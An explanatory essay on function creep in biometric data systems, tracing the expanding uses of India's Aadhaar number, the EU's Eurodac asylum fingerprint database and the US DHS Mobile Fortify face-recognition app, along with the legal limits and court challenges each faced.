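# Function creep from biometric identification to inferring intentions, and the laws on neural data

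## What function creep is, with India's identity number as an example

Function creep is the gradual, contestable expansion of a data system's use beyond the purpose for which people accepted it. People use the term most often for biometric data, which are measurements of the body or behaviour, such as fingerprints, iris scans and face images. Governments and companies collect these mainly to tell one person from another. A typical case starts with a narrow aim that few people oppose, such as stopping people from claiming the same benefit twice. Some years later, the police, the tax office or a bank also use the records.

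### The definition, and an objection to it

Hundreds of publications a year use the term "function creep", but nobody had analysed the concept until the law scholar Bert-Jaap Koops did so in *The concept of function creep* (2021). He defined it as a change in the "proper activity" of a system that processes data, where the change is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore contestable. A system's proper activity is what it is supposed to do, which may be much less than what it can do. A transformative change alters the kind of thing the system does, unlike an ordinary upgrade, which gives more of the same. The change is imperceptible because each step looks like a small extension of the last, and contestable because people who noticed it could reasonably object.

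Systems gain new functions all the time, and people usually call that innovation. For Koops, function creep differs because people do not sufficiently acknowledge the change as transformative, so the discussion it calls for does not take place. On this account, a drastic change that a government announces, defends and puts to a vote is not function creep, while a modest-looking one that goes unnoticed may be. Someone who uses the term is claiming that a series of small steps has produced a different kind of system, and is asking for the missing debate. Using the term does not establish whether the new use is harmful.

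Arif Kornweitz, a researcher on AI and humanitarian ethics, thinks this way of talking excuses designers too easily. In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Kornweitz argues that face recognition and similar systems "are built to be repurposed", and that function creep is how algorithmic systems operate. The word "creep" suggests that a well-run system has a fixed function and that departures from it are accidents. In one of the essay's examples, the mere possibility of a new use put people at risk, although the system had not departed from its function. The United Nations World Food Programme, which keeps biometric data on aid recipients, announced a logistics partnership with Palantir, an American data analytics company with ties to the intelligence sector. Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would suspect them of supplying data to American agencies and retaliate.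 According to the Programme, Palantir had no access to the recipients' data.

Koops's 2021 definition partly answers this objection, because it requires function creep to be unacknowledged but not to be rare, and a routine practice can still be unacknowledged. The objection is a bigger problem for the usual remedies. If buyers want a system partly because they can put it to new uses, a promise made at launch about its purpose offers little protection unless someone other than the operator can enforce it.

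### Four kinds of expansion

"Expansion" covers several different events, and a rule that blocks one of them may leave another untouched. Aaen and Agger Nielsen (2018), in *The Dark Side of Successful Data Intensive Projects*, a study of a healthcare data project, already named "stakeholder creep" separately from function creep. Four kinds are worth keeping apart:

- *A new purpose.* The operator puts the data to a different end. In an example from Kornweitz, a system that controls entry to company grounds starts to track attendance.
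- *A new user.* Another body gains access, as happened with Eurodac, the European asylum fingerprint database that legislators opened to police.
- *A new population.* The system takes in people whom it did not cover before, or becomes compulsory for people who could previously ignore it.
- *A new inference from the same signal.* Software draws a fresh conclusion from measurements that the system already takes. The camera at the company gate, which used to match faces to a staff list, now estimates whether the employee is tired or angry.

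A single decision can involve several of these, and some are easier for outsiders to spot than others. Adding a new user generally requires a contract, a data link or a change in the law, each of which leaves a trace, while adding a new inference may require only a software update.

### Purpose limitation, and the step from identity to state of mind

The main legal answer to function creep is purpose limitation, which forbids organisations to use data in ways incompatible with the purpose they stated when collecting them. Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". Kornweitz found two weaknesses in the rule. It is often unclear which purposes are incompatible, and police and intelligence agencies have broad mandates that let them override the limit on grounds of national security,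 so immigration records, for example, can lawfully reach the police. Some lawyers propose building the limit into the software, which would halt when a use looks incompatible and wait for a human decision. Kornweitz replied that halting the system can hurt people, such as those who need it to run before they can get their documents.

Purpose limitation also has to deal with a change in what people use biometric data to find out. Kak (2020), in *Regulating Biometrics*, described this change in the historian Jane Caplan's terms. People first used such data to ask "What person is that?", and now they also use them to ask "What type of person is that?" Identification compares a new measurement with a stored one, and other records can usually show whether the result is correct. In inference, a system draws a conclusion about a person, such as their emotion or intention, from data that do not directly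 record it. There is no stored original to compare the conclusion with, so developers have to choose a substitute for the truth, perhaps an observer's opinion of a face or the person's own later account, and any errors in the substitute carry over into the results. Kak noted that many such systems rely on debunked and racist assumptions about who looks like what "type". Many laws count measurements as biometric data only when they can identify someone, so a device that guesses the mood of an unnamed passer-by may fall outside them.

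Some newer sensors take their signals from the nervous system. The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system is the nerves that connect them to muscles and organs. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Electromyography (EMG) records the electrical activity of muscles, including those used in speech, and so picks up the effects of nerve signals after they have left the brain. The distinction matters legally because Colorado and the other American states that define neural data do not all cover the same parts of the nervous system in their definitions.

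A private right of action lets individuals sue over a breach without waiting for a public authority to act. A cure period gives a company time to correct a breach before it can face a penalty.

### Aadhaar: a welfare number and its new uses

Aadhaar is a twelve-digit number that the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) issues to residents. People who enrol give their name, date of birth, gender, address, photograph, fingerprints and iris scans, which the Authority keeps in a central database. When a holder claims a subsidy, the office handling the claim sends the number and a fresh biometric reading to the database, which returns a yes or a no. Enrolment began in 2010. According to Pam Dixon in *A Failure to "Do No Harm"*, it was voluntary, and its stated purpose was to make government subsidies easier to access. By 2016 more than a billion people had a number.

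The government argued that many poor people could not prove who they were, and that without reliable proof of identity, officials could not tell a rightful claimant from a duplicate or an invented one. The majority in the Supreme Court of India's *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India* (2018), which reviewed the scheme, largely agreed. They accepted that the failure to establish identity had been a major hindrance to welfare programmes, on which India spent 3% of its GDP, and held that enrolment empowered marginalised people by giving them a unique identity and a way to claim what the state owed them.

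Critics disputed how much of this came true. In *The Function Creep That Is Aadhaar*, an April 2017 article, the legal researcher Usha Ramanathan cited the government's own figure that only 0.03% of the first 800 million people to enrol had needed an "introducer", someone who vouches for an applicant without acceptable papers. That is about 240,000 people, which badly weakens the claim that Aadhaar gave a document to masses of people who had none. It does not weaken the argument about duplicates, since an old ration card does not show whether its holder has a second one. Ramanathan also reported that the state auditor had attributed the claimed savings from removing duplicates to falling oil prices, and that officials sometimes counted excluded claimants as "ghosts". The government's Economic Survey, citing press reports, gave authentication failure rates of 49% in Jharkhand, 37% in Rajasthan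 and 6% in Gujarat. The 2018 majority relied instead on the Authority's claim of 99.76% accuracy and called the exclusion of some beneficiaries unproven.

A parliamentary committee rejected the original Aadhaar bill in December 2011, but the government carried on without a statute. The Supreme Court then ordered that Aadhaar should not be mandatory and, as Ramanathan recounted, later limited it to six schemes, where its use would still be voluntary. Section 7 of the Aadhaar Act of 2016 let the government make benefits conditional on the number, and the Supreme Court majority held in 2018 that the Act had changed the legal position since those orders.

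Meanwhile, use of the number spread beyond welfare. Banks began to ask for it when people opened or kept accounts, which added a new purpose and a new user. In March 2017 the telecommunications department issued a circular, with no legislation behind it, ordering phone companies to re-verify every existing mobile subscriber through Aadhaar. This also added a new purpose and a new user. The same year, a new section of the Income Tax Act required people to link Aadhaar to their Permanent Account Number, the tax office's identifier. The finance minister argued that this would leave less scope for fraud and evasion, because one person could no longer hold several tax numbers. Ramanathan objected that the tax office could already find duplicates, having cancelled 1,156,894 of these numbers by April 2016. Linking added a new purpose and a new population, since it was compulsory even for taxpayers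 who had never claimed a subsidy.

Most of this was noticeable. Ramanathan wrote that the function creep was "not creeping in, but stomping all over us". Section 57 of the 2016 Act permitted any company or person to use Aadhaar to establish identity "for any purpose", under a law or just a contract. This illustrates Kornweitz's point, since the legislature had written repurposing into the design.

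### The 2018 limit and how it came undone

On 26 September 2018 a five-judge bench of the Supreme Court of India upheld most of the scheme but narrowed it. The majority considered whether each use was authorised by law, served a legitimate aim and was proportionate. It upheld the use for welfare, although the judges conceded that enrolment "virtually becomes compulsory" for anyone who wants a benefit. It also upheld the tax link, but struck down the telephone circular because no law backed it. Private companies, such as banks and phone operators, could no longer require the number for registration (Fortune, 2018). Schools could not require it for admission. The Authority could keep authentication records for only six months, whereas its regulations had allowed it to archive them for five more years.

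The majority struck down the part of section 57 that allowed private use by contract, for two reasons. A contract is not a law, so the intrusion on privacy lacked legal authority, and the provision would let companies exploit people's biometric and demographic information commercially. Parliament can fix the first problem by passing a law, but a law permitting private use would not necessarily prevent commercial exploitation.

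Justice Chandrachud dissented and would have struck down the whole Act. He warned that once every database contains the Aadhaar number, anyone with access can use it to link them and reconstruct a profile of a person's life. This is a new inference in the sense used above, though it comes from joining records and not from the fingerprint. The majority thought the design prevented such profiling, because the Authority does not learn the purpose or place of an authentication and the law forbids merging the separate stores of data.

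On 2 March 2019, just over five months after the judgment, the government issued an ordinance, a temporary law made without a vote in parliament. It presented the measure as compliance with the court, according to Scroll.in's *Cabinet approves ordinance to make Aadhaar voluntary for phones and banking* (2019). The permanent version, published in the Gazette of India as the *Aadhaar and Other Laws (Amendment) Act, 2019* (2019), followed in July. It deleted section 57 but added section 4(4), which allowed an entity to perform authentication if another Act of Parliament permitted it, or if the entity sought authentication for a purpose that the central government prescribed "in the interest of State". Private bodies could therefore use Aadhaar authentication again under these conditions, and ministers could add new purposes by rule.

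The amendment did include protections. Companies had to obtain informed consent, and they could not refuse service to someone who declined authentication unless an Act of Parliament made it mandatory. A separate "offline" method let businesses check identity without collecting the number or any biometric data. The Gazette of India text also has a purpose limitation rule in section 29(3), under which a company may use identity information only for purposes that it has told the individual in writing. The rule does not limit how many purposes the state may approve.

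Enforcement stayed mostly with the Authority. Individuals gained the power to bring criminal complaints for certain offences, as the 2018 majority had recommended. But civil penalties, of up to ten million rupees per breach, require a complaint by the Authority, and the Act bars civil courts from hearing matters that the Authority's adjudicating officer can decide. Individuals therefore cannot sue for those penalties, and the Authority, which runs the system, chooses which of the system's users to pursue.

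The government expanded the permitted uses of Aadhaar authentication on 31 January 2025. Its 2020 rules had allowed authentication for listed purposes, prefaced by general aims such as good governance and "preventing leakage of public funds". The Gazette of India's *Aadhaar Authentication for Good Governance (Social Welfare, Innovation, Knowledge) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025) removed that preface and made part of it, residents' "ease of living" and better access to services, a separate purpose. Under the new rules, "any entity" outside government can send a proposal to the relevant ministry, which forwards it if it finds the use to be in the interest of the state. The Authority then examines the proposal, and the central government authorises the ministry to publish the approval. The Ministry of Electronics and IT's *Notification of Aadhaar Authentication for Good Governance (Social Welfare,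 Innovation, Knowledge) Amendment* (2025) named e-commerce, travel, tourism, hospitality and health as sectors that would benefit, and said that both service providers and their users would have "trusted transactions".

The 2025 change added new users and a new purpose. Its defenders can fairly say that it complies with the letter of the judgment, since private access now requires a statute, a published rule and official approval, where a contract used to be enough. But "ease of living" covers almost any use, and a hotel checking in a guest does not protect public funds. The court's ban on private use by contract formally remains, but it has largely stopped keeping companies away from the database, even though no later bench overruled the judgment.

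The system has kept growing. By September 2026 it handled about 100 million authentications a day, and the Authority was preparing for 250 to 300 million, according to Business Today's *UIDAI launches new face authentication software development kit to ease Aadhaar access* (2026). The new software lets partner banks and businesses run face authentication locally. The system may next expand to Indians abroad, according to Macdonald's *UIDAI plans Aadhaar reforms for Indians abroad as it broadens domestic use* (2026). Within welfare, the state has tightened compulsion by requiring buyers of subsidised cooking gas to authenticate biometrically from 1 October 2026. Burt (2026), in *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India's digital ID mandatory*, took this rule as a sign of how little remains voluntary.

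The 2018 judgment had also kept Aadhaar out of school admissions, and officials worked around that limit too. The education ministry later devised a lifelong academic identifier linked to Aadhaar, nominally with parental consent, but parents told the court that a national examination board required the identifier for exam registration. In *Abhishek Baxi v. Union of India* (2026), an order of 20 July, the Supreme Court of India directed authorities across the country to implement an earlier ruling on adding a refusal option to the consent form. It also held that any use of the data must be purpose-limited. It did not strike down the scheme, and it left the government, which it had not yet heard, free to seek clarification.

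In June 2026, a petition reached the same court seeking to stop officials from treating Aadhaar as proof of citizenship, domicile, address or date of birth (Shrivastava, 2026, *Supreme Court Seeks Centre, States' Response On Plea Against Using Aadhaar Card*). This kind of use is closer to inference. Enrolment was open to residents whether or not they were citizens, so an official who treats the number as proof of citizenship draws a conclusion that the data do not contain.

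## Eurodac: an asylum fingerprint database opened to police

The European Union expanded Eurodac, its database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, by passing laws, whereas Indian officials extended Aadhaar partly through circulars and contracts. The first Eurodac regulation dates from 2000. A rewritten version in 2013 opened the database to police, and another in 2024 made migration control one of its main aims.

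### 2000: which country handles the claim

The Dublin Convention, an agreement among European states, makes one country responsible for each asylum claim, often the one the person entered through. Officials therefore need to know whether an applicant has already claimed asylum or crossed the border somewhere else. The 2000 regulation set up a central fingerprint database so they could check, and the system began operating on 15 January 2003 (Jacob 2025, *Managing migration through data*).

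National authorities fingerprinted anyone aged 14 or over who applied for asylum or was caught crossing an external border irregularly. The system kept applicants' prints for ten years. According to Nexus Security's *Resistance is useless*, it kept border-crossers' prints for two years and blocked the data of anyone who gained refugee status. Asylum and immigration officials could also check the prints of someone they found staying illegally, but the system did not keep those prints. Police had no access to the system.

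### 2013: police and Europol

In November 2005, less than three years after Eurodac's launch, the European Commission proposed letting security authorities search the database in well-defined cases, where they had a substantiated suspicion that a terrorist or serious criminal had applied for asylum. The Commission said that because the database holds people with clean records, the crime had to be grave enough to justify searching it, and the threshold always had to be much higher than for a criminal database.

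Peter Hustinx opposed the plan. He was then European Data Protection Supervisor, the official who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Techdirt's *Classic Function Creep* quotes him as saying that collecting data "doesn't mean that it should be used for another purpose", and that such reuse could badly harm the people concerned.

The 2013 regulation was adopted, and since 20 July 2015 it has allowed designated national police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, to compare fingerprints with those in Eurodac to prevent, detect or investigate terrorism and other serious crimes. The main argument for this was that investigators need the fullest information available. Sometimes the only evidence at a crime scene is a latent print (one left on a surface), and the person who left it may not be in any criminal database.

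In 2013, legislators also cut the storage period for border-crossers to 18 months, but they removed the block on refugees' data. According to *Eurodac Annual Statistics 2025*, published by eu-LISA, the agency that runs the database, police could search a refugee's prints under these rules for three years after the refugee was granted protection. The system then hid the prints from police, but asylum authorities could still search them.

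Eurodac kept applicants' prints for ten years, so police searching it in 2015 could find prints given years earlier, when the law did not allow police to search them. Asylum seekers could not have learned of this use from the rules in force when they applied.

### 2024: migration control, faces and younger children

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358* (2024) lists ten purposes for Eurodac. The first is still to support the asylum system. Its purposes now also include controlling irregular immigration, identifying people staying illegally, protecting children, producing statistics, and supporting the EU's visa and travel authorisation systems.

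Under the 2013 rules, a Eurodac entry held fingerprints, the person's sex, a reference number and some details of the application, but no name. An entry now also includes a face image, name, date of birth, nationality and, if the person has an identity document, a colour copy of it. The minimum age fell from 14 to six. In *Eurodac Unmasked*, Ferraris and Celoria counted six groups that the regulation covers, including people rescued at sea and people admitted through resettlement schemes. Another group, people under temporary protection, will enter the database only after a three-year delay, and the regulation exempts people covered by the current scheme for those who fled the war in Ukraine.

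Eurodac still keeps applicants' data for ten years. It now keeps data on people who entered irregularly for five years, up from 18 months, according to the Council of the EU's *Eurodac database*. It also keeps data on people found staying illegally for five years, whereas the old system discarded their prints after comparison. This last change could add many records, as authorities submitted 283,879 sets of prints from such people in 2025, although some of them may have appeared more than once. The system erases a person's data early if they become a citizen of a member state.

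The legislators gave a separate reason for each addition:

- *Returns.* States struggle to identify people whom they want to deport, and a document copy makes it easier to get travel papers from the country of origin.
- *Children.* Biometric records can help to trace missing children and reunite families.
- *Face images.* Some people have damaged fingertips, whether by accident or on purpose. Officials should still prefer fingerprints and compare a face alone only when they cannot take prints.
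- *Police searches by name.* Investigators sometimes have a suspect's personal details but no fingerprint.

Each of these reasons is plausible on its own, which makes their combined effect easy to miss. The system now links all of a person's entries "in one sequence", so officials can follow someone from a sea rescue to an asylum claim and on to another country. The database, which in 2000 showed whether someone had a record elsewhere, can now hold an outline of their movements over several years.

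The 2024 regulation also introduced a security flag, which officials add when checks suggest that a person "could pose a threat to internal security". The flag is a prediction about what someone might do, so it is closer to inference than to identification. Ferraris and Celoria called the grounds for it deliberately broad and objected that it places people under suspicion before they have acted. The text is somewhat narrower than this suggests, because officials may flag someone only if the person is violent, is unlawfully armed, or shows clear signs of involvement in terrorism or another offence on a list drawn up for European arrest warrants. The regulation defines violence as physical harm that would amount to a crime. However, officials can add the flag without a conviction, and other states' asylum authorities will see it when they examine the claim. Under the regulation, those authorities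 must assess each claim individually, and the state should erase the flag if an investigation finds insufficient grounds.

### How often police search it

At the end of 2025 Eurodac held 7.1 million sets of fingerprints, 6.8 million of them from asylum applications. eu-LISA counted these police searches:

| Year | National police | Europol |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 (from July) | 95 | 0 |
| 2016 | 326 | 0 |
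| 2017 | 550 | 114 |
| 2018 | 296 | 10 |
| 2019 | 449 | 0 |
| 2020 | 206 | 2 |
| 2021 | 446 | 20 |
| 2022 | 1,491 | 53 |
| 2023 | 1,592 | 517 |
| 2024 | 858 | 1,129 |
| 2025 | 362 | 741 |

That makes about 9,300 searches in ten and a half years. When it published the 2025 figures, eu-LISA stressed that police and Europol work under "strict conditions" and that their 1,103 searches that year made up less than 0.1% of the system's traffic. The low number of searches is good evidence that police have not used Eurodac as a routine criminal database. The percentage is less informative because it mostly reflects how many asylum seekers the authorities processed. Each search also runs against millions of sets of prints, so even a small number of searches exposes many people to a possible match.

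The benefit to police is hard to judge. National forces made 362 searches in 2025 and recorded 35 hits, but one search can evidently produce several hits, since Hungary recorded 16 from six searches. The number of hits is therefore not a count of successful searches. Most searches used latent prints, for which the system returns a list of likely candidates instead of a simple match. A hit also shows only that the person has a record in Eurodac, and the statistics do not show whether it led to an arrest or a conviction.

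Immigration authorities use the database far more than police do. In 2025 the system found 210,471 matches between a new asylum application and an earlier one in another country, and 130,296 matches between someone staying illegally and an asylum application elsewhere. In August 2026, Euractiv's *Eurodac-Daten stellen die EU-Migrationsvorschriften auf die Probe* described detecting such onward movement as Eurodac's main use, and reported that finding people had not settled which country should deal with them.

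### The launch in June 2026

The new system started on its planned date, 12 June 2026, but only in part. In May, the European Commission's *State of play on the implementation of the Pact* (2026) had reported that eleven member states were fully on track and sixteen were still in difficulty. The Commission and eu-LISA had agreed to launch only the strictly necessary functions and add the rest by the end of the year. eu-LISA's *New Eurodac enters operation* confirmed that the system could process face images and was connected to the Common Identity Repository, a shared store of identity data. A few days later, the agency's management board called the launch a "first phase" and said close monitoring was continuing (eu-LISA, 2026).

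Eurodac broke down on its first day, during an update. The Dutch immigration service said the fault affected several countries and that the database had not been fully operational beforehand, according to Reuters' *EU asylum database malfunctions on migration pact launch day* (2026). An EU spokesperson replied that technical glitches were normal on the first day of a new system. Nieuws.nl's *Storing Eurodac opgelost, meldt IND* (2026) reported that the Dutch service announced the same evening that the fault was over and that it expected little delay to asylum cases.

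National preparations remained uneven. Slovenia's parliament passed the law the country needed to send data to the new system only in late June, according to Biometric Update's *Eurodac rollout exposes uneven readiness across EU*. Poland was already using the system at its borders, although its government had refused to fully carry out the Pact on Migration and Asylum, the package of laws that includes the 2024 regulation. A Polish deputy minister said the country would apply the parts that tighten migration policy.

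The Commission planned to open the EU's new travel authorisation system at the end of 2026 and expected it to use Eurodac once open. eu-LISA is also working to link Eurodac to a tool that compares identities across several EU databases, according to Biometric Update's *EU rolls out new Eurodac system with facial biometrics, interoperability*.

### The objections and the safeguards

In December 2023, while legislators were still negotiating, dozens of civil society organisations, including European Digital Rights, Privacy International and Access Now, asked the EU to stop the expansion. Biometric Update's *Renewed attack on EU’s proposed Eurodac biometric upgrade* reported that they objected to collecting more records from more kinds of people and cited evidence of error and bias in face recognition. The preference for fingerprints partly addresses the concern about accuracy, as does a rule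 that a trained expert should check any match based on a face alone, but neither addresses the objection to scale. In 2026 the EU's own asylum agency, the EUAA, noted in *Eurodac system* that some observers feared the database would lead authorities to treat applicants as potential security threats and so weaken the humanitarian basis of asylum law.

The EU institutions respond that police can search Eurodac only under certain conditions and that every search is recorded in the statistics. Under the 2024 regulation, a police unit sends a request with reasons to a verifying authority. The authority checks that the request concerns a specific case of terrorism or serious crime and that a search is likely to help substantially. Police must first have searched their own biometric databases and the fingerprint systems of other member states. If the conditions are met, the verifying authority forwards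 the request without the reasons.

Since the reasons go no further, the check depends on the verifying authority. It must act independently, but it may belong to the same organisation as the police unit that wants the search. In urgent cases it can forward the request immediately and verify it afterwards. Police can also skip searching elsewhere first if the Common Identity Repository indicates that Eurodac holds the person's data. The link between the databases has therefore relaxed a condition meant to make police try other sources before Eurodac. The European Parliament and Council openly aimed for "broader and simpler access", whereas the Commission had described exceptional searches in 2005. The low numbers up to 2025 come from the older, stricter rules, so they are a poor guide to what police will do under the new ones.

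National data protection authorities supervise their own countries' use of Eurodac, while the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU agencies. People in the database can ask to see, correct or erase their data. The regulation calls on member states to penalise anyone who processes Eurodac data unlawfully and contrary to its purpose.

### Purpose limitation when legislators set the purpose

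These remedies apply when someone breaks the rules. An officer who looks up a neighbour in Eurodac violates purpose limitation, because the regulation allows the data to be used only for the purposes listed in its own text and in six other EU laws. The principle gives much less protection against the Parliament and the Council, which write that list. They acknowledged that police access was "a further development to the original purpose" of the database, and then made it one of the official purposes.

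It is debatable whether this is function creep under Koops's definition, since the EU institutions published their proposals and argued over the latest one for years. But the people in the database had little part in that debate. They are not EU citizens and cannot vote for the European Parliament. They also face consequences if they refuse to give their fingerprints, and the regulation allows proportionate coercion of children as a last resort.

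Courts can still intervene, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires any limit on privacy to have a basis in law, to be necessary and to be proportionate to a genuine public aim. India's telephone circular failed for lack of a legal basis, but that argument is of little use against Eurodac because each expansion came with a regulation. A challenger would have to show that an expansion was unnecessary or excessive. On police access, governments can cite the small number of searches as proof of restraint, while opponents can ask why police needed easier access to a database that national forces searched only 362 times in 2025.

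## Mobile Fortify: border photographs used to identify people on American streets

The United States Department of Homeland Security (DHS) needed no new statute to start using border photographs to identify people on the street, whereas the European Union had to pass a regulation each time it opened Eurodac to new users. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the DHS agency that checks travellers and holds their photographs, developed a phone app called Mobile Fortify to search them. Agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that finds and deports people who are already in the country, can also use the app. ICE's version went into operation on 20 May 2025, according to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, the department's public list of its AI systems.

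### How a scan works

The agent photographs someone's face with a phone, and the app sends the picture to CBP. CBP compares it with stored images, using technology from the Japanese company NEC, and returns possible matches. The search starts with the Traveler Verification Service, which CBP ordinarily uses to recognise people entering or leaving the country. If that search finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingertips, and the app checks the prints against IDENT, the largest biometric database in the US government. DHS described this sequence in a 2025 internal privacy review, which the news site 404 Media obtained through a records request. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* (2025) summarises the review.

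After a match, the agent sees the person's name, date of birth, nationality and immigration file number, and whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation. 404 Media's *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* reports these details from user manuals, and says the app also draws on State Department, FBI and state records. The app searches a second collection of faces, which ICE described in a leaked email as a gallery of people about whom CBP holds "derogatory information" (quoted in Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters*, 2025). The agent can then run a "Super Query" for connected vehicles, addresses, phone numbers and firearms.

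The 2025 manuals gave the number of images as 200 million, while Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) put it at more than 1.2 billion across the databases behind the app. The figures probably differ because the larger one covers everything in the linked databases and the smaller one covers only the images that a face scan searches.

DHS wrote in its privacy review that "ICE does not provide the opportunity for individuals to decline or consent" to a scan. Agents may scan people "regardless of citizenship or immigration status", and DHS keeps each new photograph for 15 years, even if it matches nothing or shows a US citizen. Just Futures Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, points out that DHS also stores where the agent took the photograph. A citizen who has never left the country can therefore end up in a border agency's records if an agent scans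 them as they walk past an immigration raid.

### Why street scans go wrong more easily

A traveller at a border desk hands over a passport, which gives the officer a claimed identity to check, but a person on the street may not offer one. ICE told its staff to use the app on "people whose identity ICE officers do not know", so the software has to search millions of faces for the closest match, often using a hurried photograph taken in bad light. WIRED reported in February 2026 that the app could not verify people's identities, although DHS presented it as a tool for doing so.

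DHS's inventory describes the results as "possible matches", but ICE has apparently treated them as more than that. In November 2025 a coalition of civil liberties groups wrote to the department's chief privacy officer that ICE agents could treat a match as settling a person's immigration status, even against contrary evidence. In the letter, published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), the groups noted that CBP itself does not do this at the border, where officers check a person's documents when a face match is in doubt.

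The app has made known mistakes, including misidentifying the same woman twice (Cox, 2026, *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*). The coalition cited another case, in which ICE wrongly decided that a US citizen could be deported "based on biometric confirmation of his identity". The press reported that case in April 2025, a month before Mobile Fortify's official start date, so it is stronger evidence about ICE's trust in biometric matches than about this app.

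By February 2026, agents had used the app about 100,000 times. The few publicised errors can't be used to calculate an error rate, because a wrong match usually becomes public only if it leads to an arrest or a dispute. If one scan in a thousand were wrong, about 100 people would have been mistaken for someone else. Errors are also unlikely to affect all groups equally. The coalition cited federal tests in which face recognition made more errors on women and people of colour, and argued that ICE mainly scans people of colour.

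### Minnesota, and the people who filmed the agents

In early 2026 DHS sent thousands of agents to Minnesota for an immigration campaign called Operation Metro Surge. The City of Minneapolis estimated that the campaign led to 4,000 arrests. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) wrote in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* that Mobile Fortify was integral to the campaign and that agents recorded citizens as well as migrants.

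Many of those citizens had come to watch the agents. Residents followed and filmed them, especially after immigration officers shot dead two Minneapolis residents, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, in January. The agents also collected information on the residents. A DHS memo asked agents in Minnesota to "capture all images, license plates, identifications, and general information" on protesters and "agitators", so that the department could hold it in one consolidated form. ICE officials later confirmed to Reuters that the agency had been tracking protesters in an internal database for several months. Reuters reported that the database held names, photos, locations and "actions that provoked suspicion". ACLU's *Complaint* (2026), filed by the American Civil Liberties Union to obtain government records on the practice, cites the reports on both the memo and the database.

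That last category records an agent's judgment about what the person was up to. In Maine, agents told observers that they would be added to a database of "domestic terrorists". It is not clear that such a database exists. An agent who points a phone at someone's face also may not be running a search. But at an ICE facility in Maryland, officers allegedly told an observer that they had learned the observer's identity from a face recognition search.

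### A version for local police

DHS has also extended face scanning to state and local police. Section 287(g) of immigration law lets ICE deputise these officers to carry out some immigration duties. By early 2026, ICE had signed more than 1,300 such agreements with over 1,100 agencies. In June, Cox revealed a plan to offer a face recognition app to potentially more than a thousand of these agencies.

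ICE calls this app the Task Force Module. The photograph an officer takes goes to CBP, which searches more than 250 million DHS and visa records, according to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*. The officer does not see the person's file, but receives a text message with either an instruction not to detain the person under ICE's authority or a reference code for getting more information from ICE. DHS keeps the photograph and its location for 15 years, as with Mobile Fortify, and the person receives no privacy notice. ICE's privacy office acknowledged that officers might photograph US citizens.

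Biometric Update wrote that the module was probably Mobile Fortify under another name. The description fits Mobile Identify at least as well. CBP released that app for deputised police in November 2025, and it displays an instruction either to contact ICE or to let the person go. Whatever the module is called, some local police had access to an ICE face recognition app by 19 June 2026, according to *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026).

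Limiting what officers see gives some protection against snooping but none against false matches, and it leaves officers with less information to spot them. Nate Wessler of the ACLU called the privacy review "embarrassingly cursory" and objected that the app would draw police into immigration decisions they have no training to make.

### The department's justification, and why no new law was needed

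DHS has said little in public to defend the app. When 404 Media asked about it in October 2025, the department said it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods". In its own paperwork, DHS argues that agents in the field work with limited information spread over several systems, and that a single search helps them enforce immigration law and protect victims. It also argues that officers cannot know whether a person is a citizen before identifying them. This is true, and it means that the app cannot exclude citizens when it collects photographs, but it does not explain why DHS has to keep a citizen's photograph for 15 years.

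DHS relied on privacy documents it had already published. The Privacy Act of 1974 requires federal agencies to announce what records they keep on people and how they use them, and to give the public 30 days to comment on a new use. DHS also prepares privacy impact assessments for sensitive systems. Its reviewers accepted that Mobile Fortify needed an assessment, but decided "existing privacy documentation is sufficient". ICE's privacy office reached the same conclusion about the local police app and approved it for three years, provided the collection and use of the data don't change.

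The coalition's letter showed that one of these older documents covers only fingerprints and photographs of people whom ICE is investigating or can deport, whereas agents use Mobile Fortify on anyone they happen to meet. DHS in effect treated the street scans as part of its existing practice, which is the kind of unacknowledged change Koops described.

Congress had authorised a biometric system to track noncitizens entering and leaving the country, as Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet* recounted, and in July 2025 it gave CBP roughly $6 billion for technology. It had also written the 287(g) programme into law decades earlier. DHS could therefore combine a database, a budget and deputised officers that it already had. No statute required or clearly prohibited searching the photographs from a street in Minneapolis.

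The more specific limits came from the executive branch's own rules. A 2023 DHS directive barred officials from using a face match as the sole basis for law enforcement action. The department removed the directive from its website in the first month of President Trump's second term, according to States Newsroom's *Suit alleges Homeland Security targeted people observing, protesting immigration agents* (2026). Nine months later, privacy lawyers were still asking in the coalition's letter whether the directive applied.

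The White House budget office also requires agencies to test high-impact AI systems, assess their effects and offer people a way to appeal. In its January 2026 inventory, eight months after Mobile Fortify launched, DHS listed all of these as "in-progress" for the app. The budget office had told agencies to discontinue any high-impact system that did not comply by 3 April. DHS did not update the inventory until July, when it filled in most of the missing entries for its high-impact systems, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Agents were still using Mobile Fortify in June, and for about three months after the deadline the public could not tell whether the app met the requirements.

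### The lawsuits

Challengers have mostly had to find a law that forbids what DHS is doing, and they cannot easily use state biometric privacy statutes, which target private companies. A suit filed in Illinois in January 2026 challenges the immigration campaign there, including the use of Mobile Fortify. In February, observers in Maine sued over tracking and intimidation, in *Hilton v. Mullin*. The ACLU sued on 10 June, seeking only records that DHS and its agencies had failed to hand over by the legal deadline.

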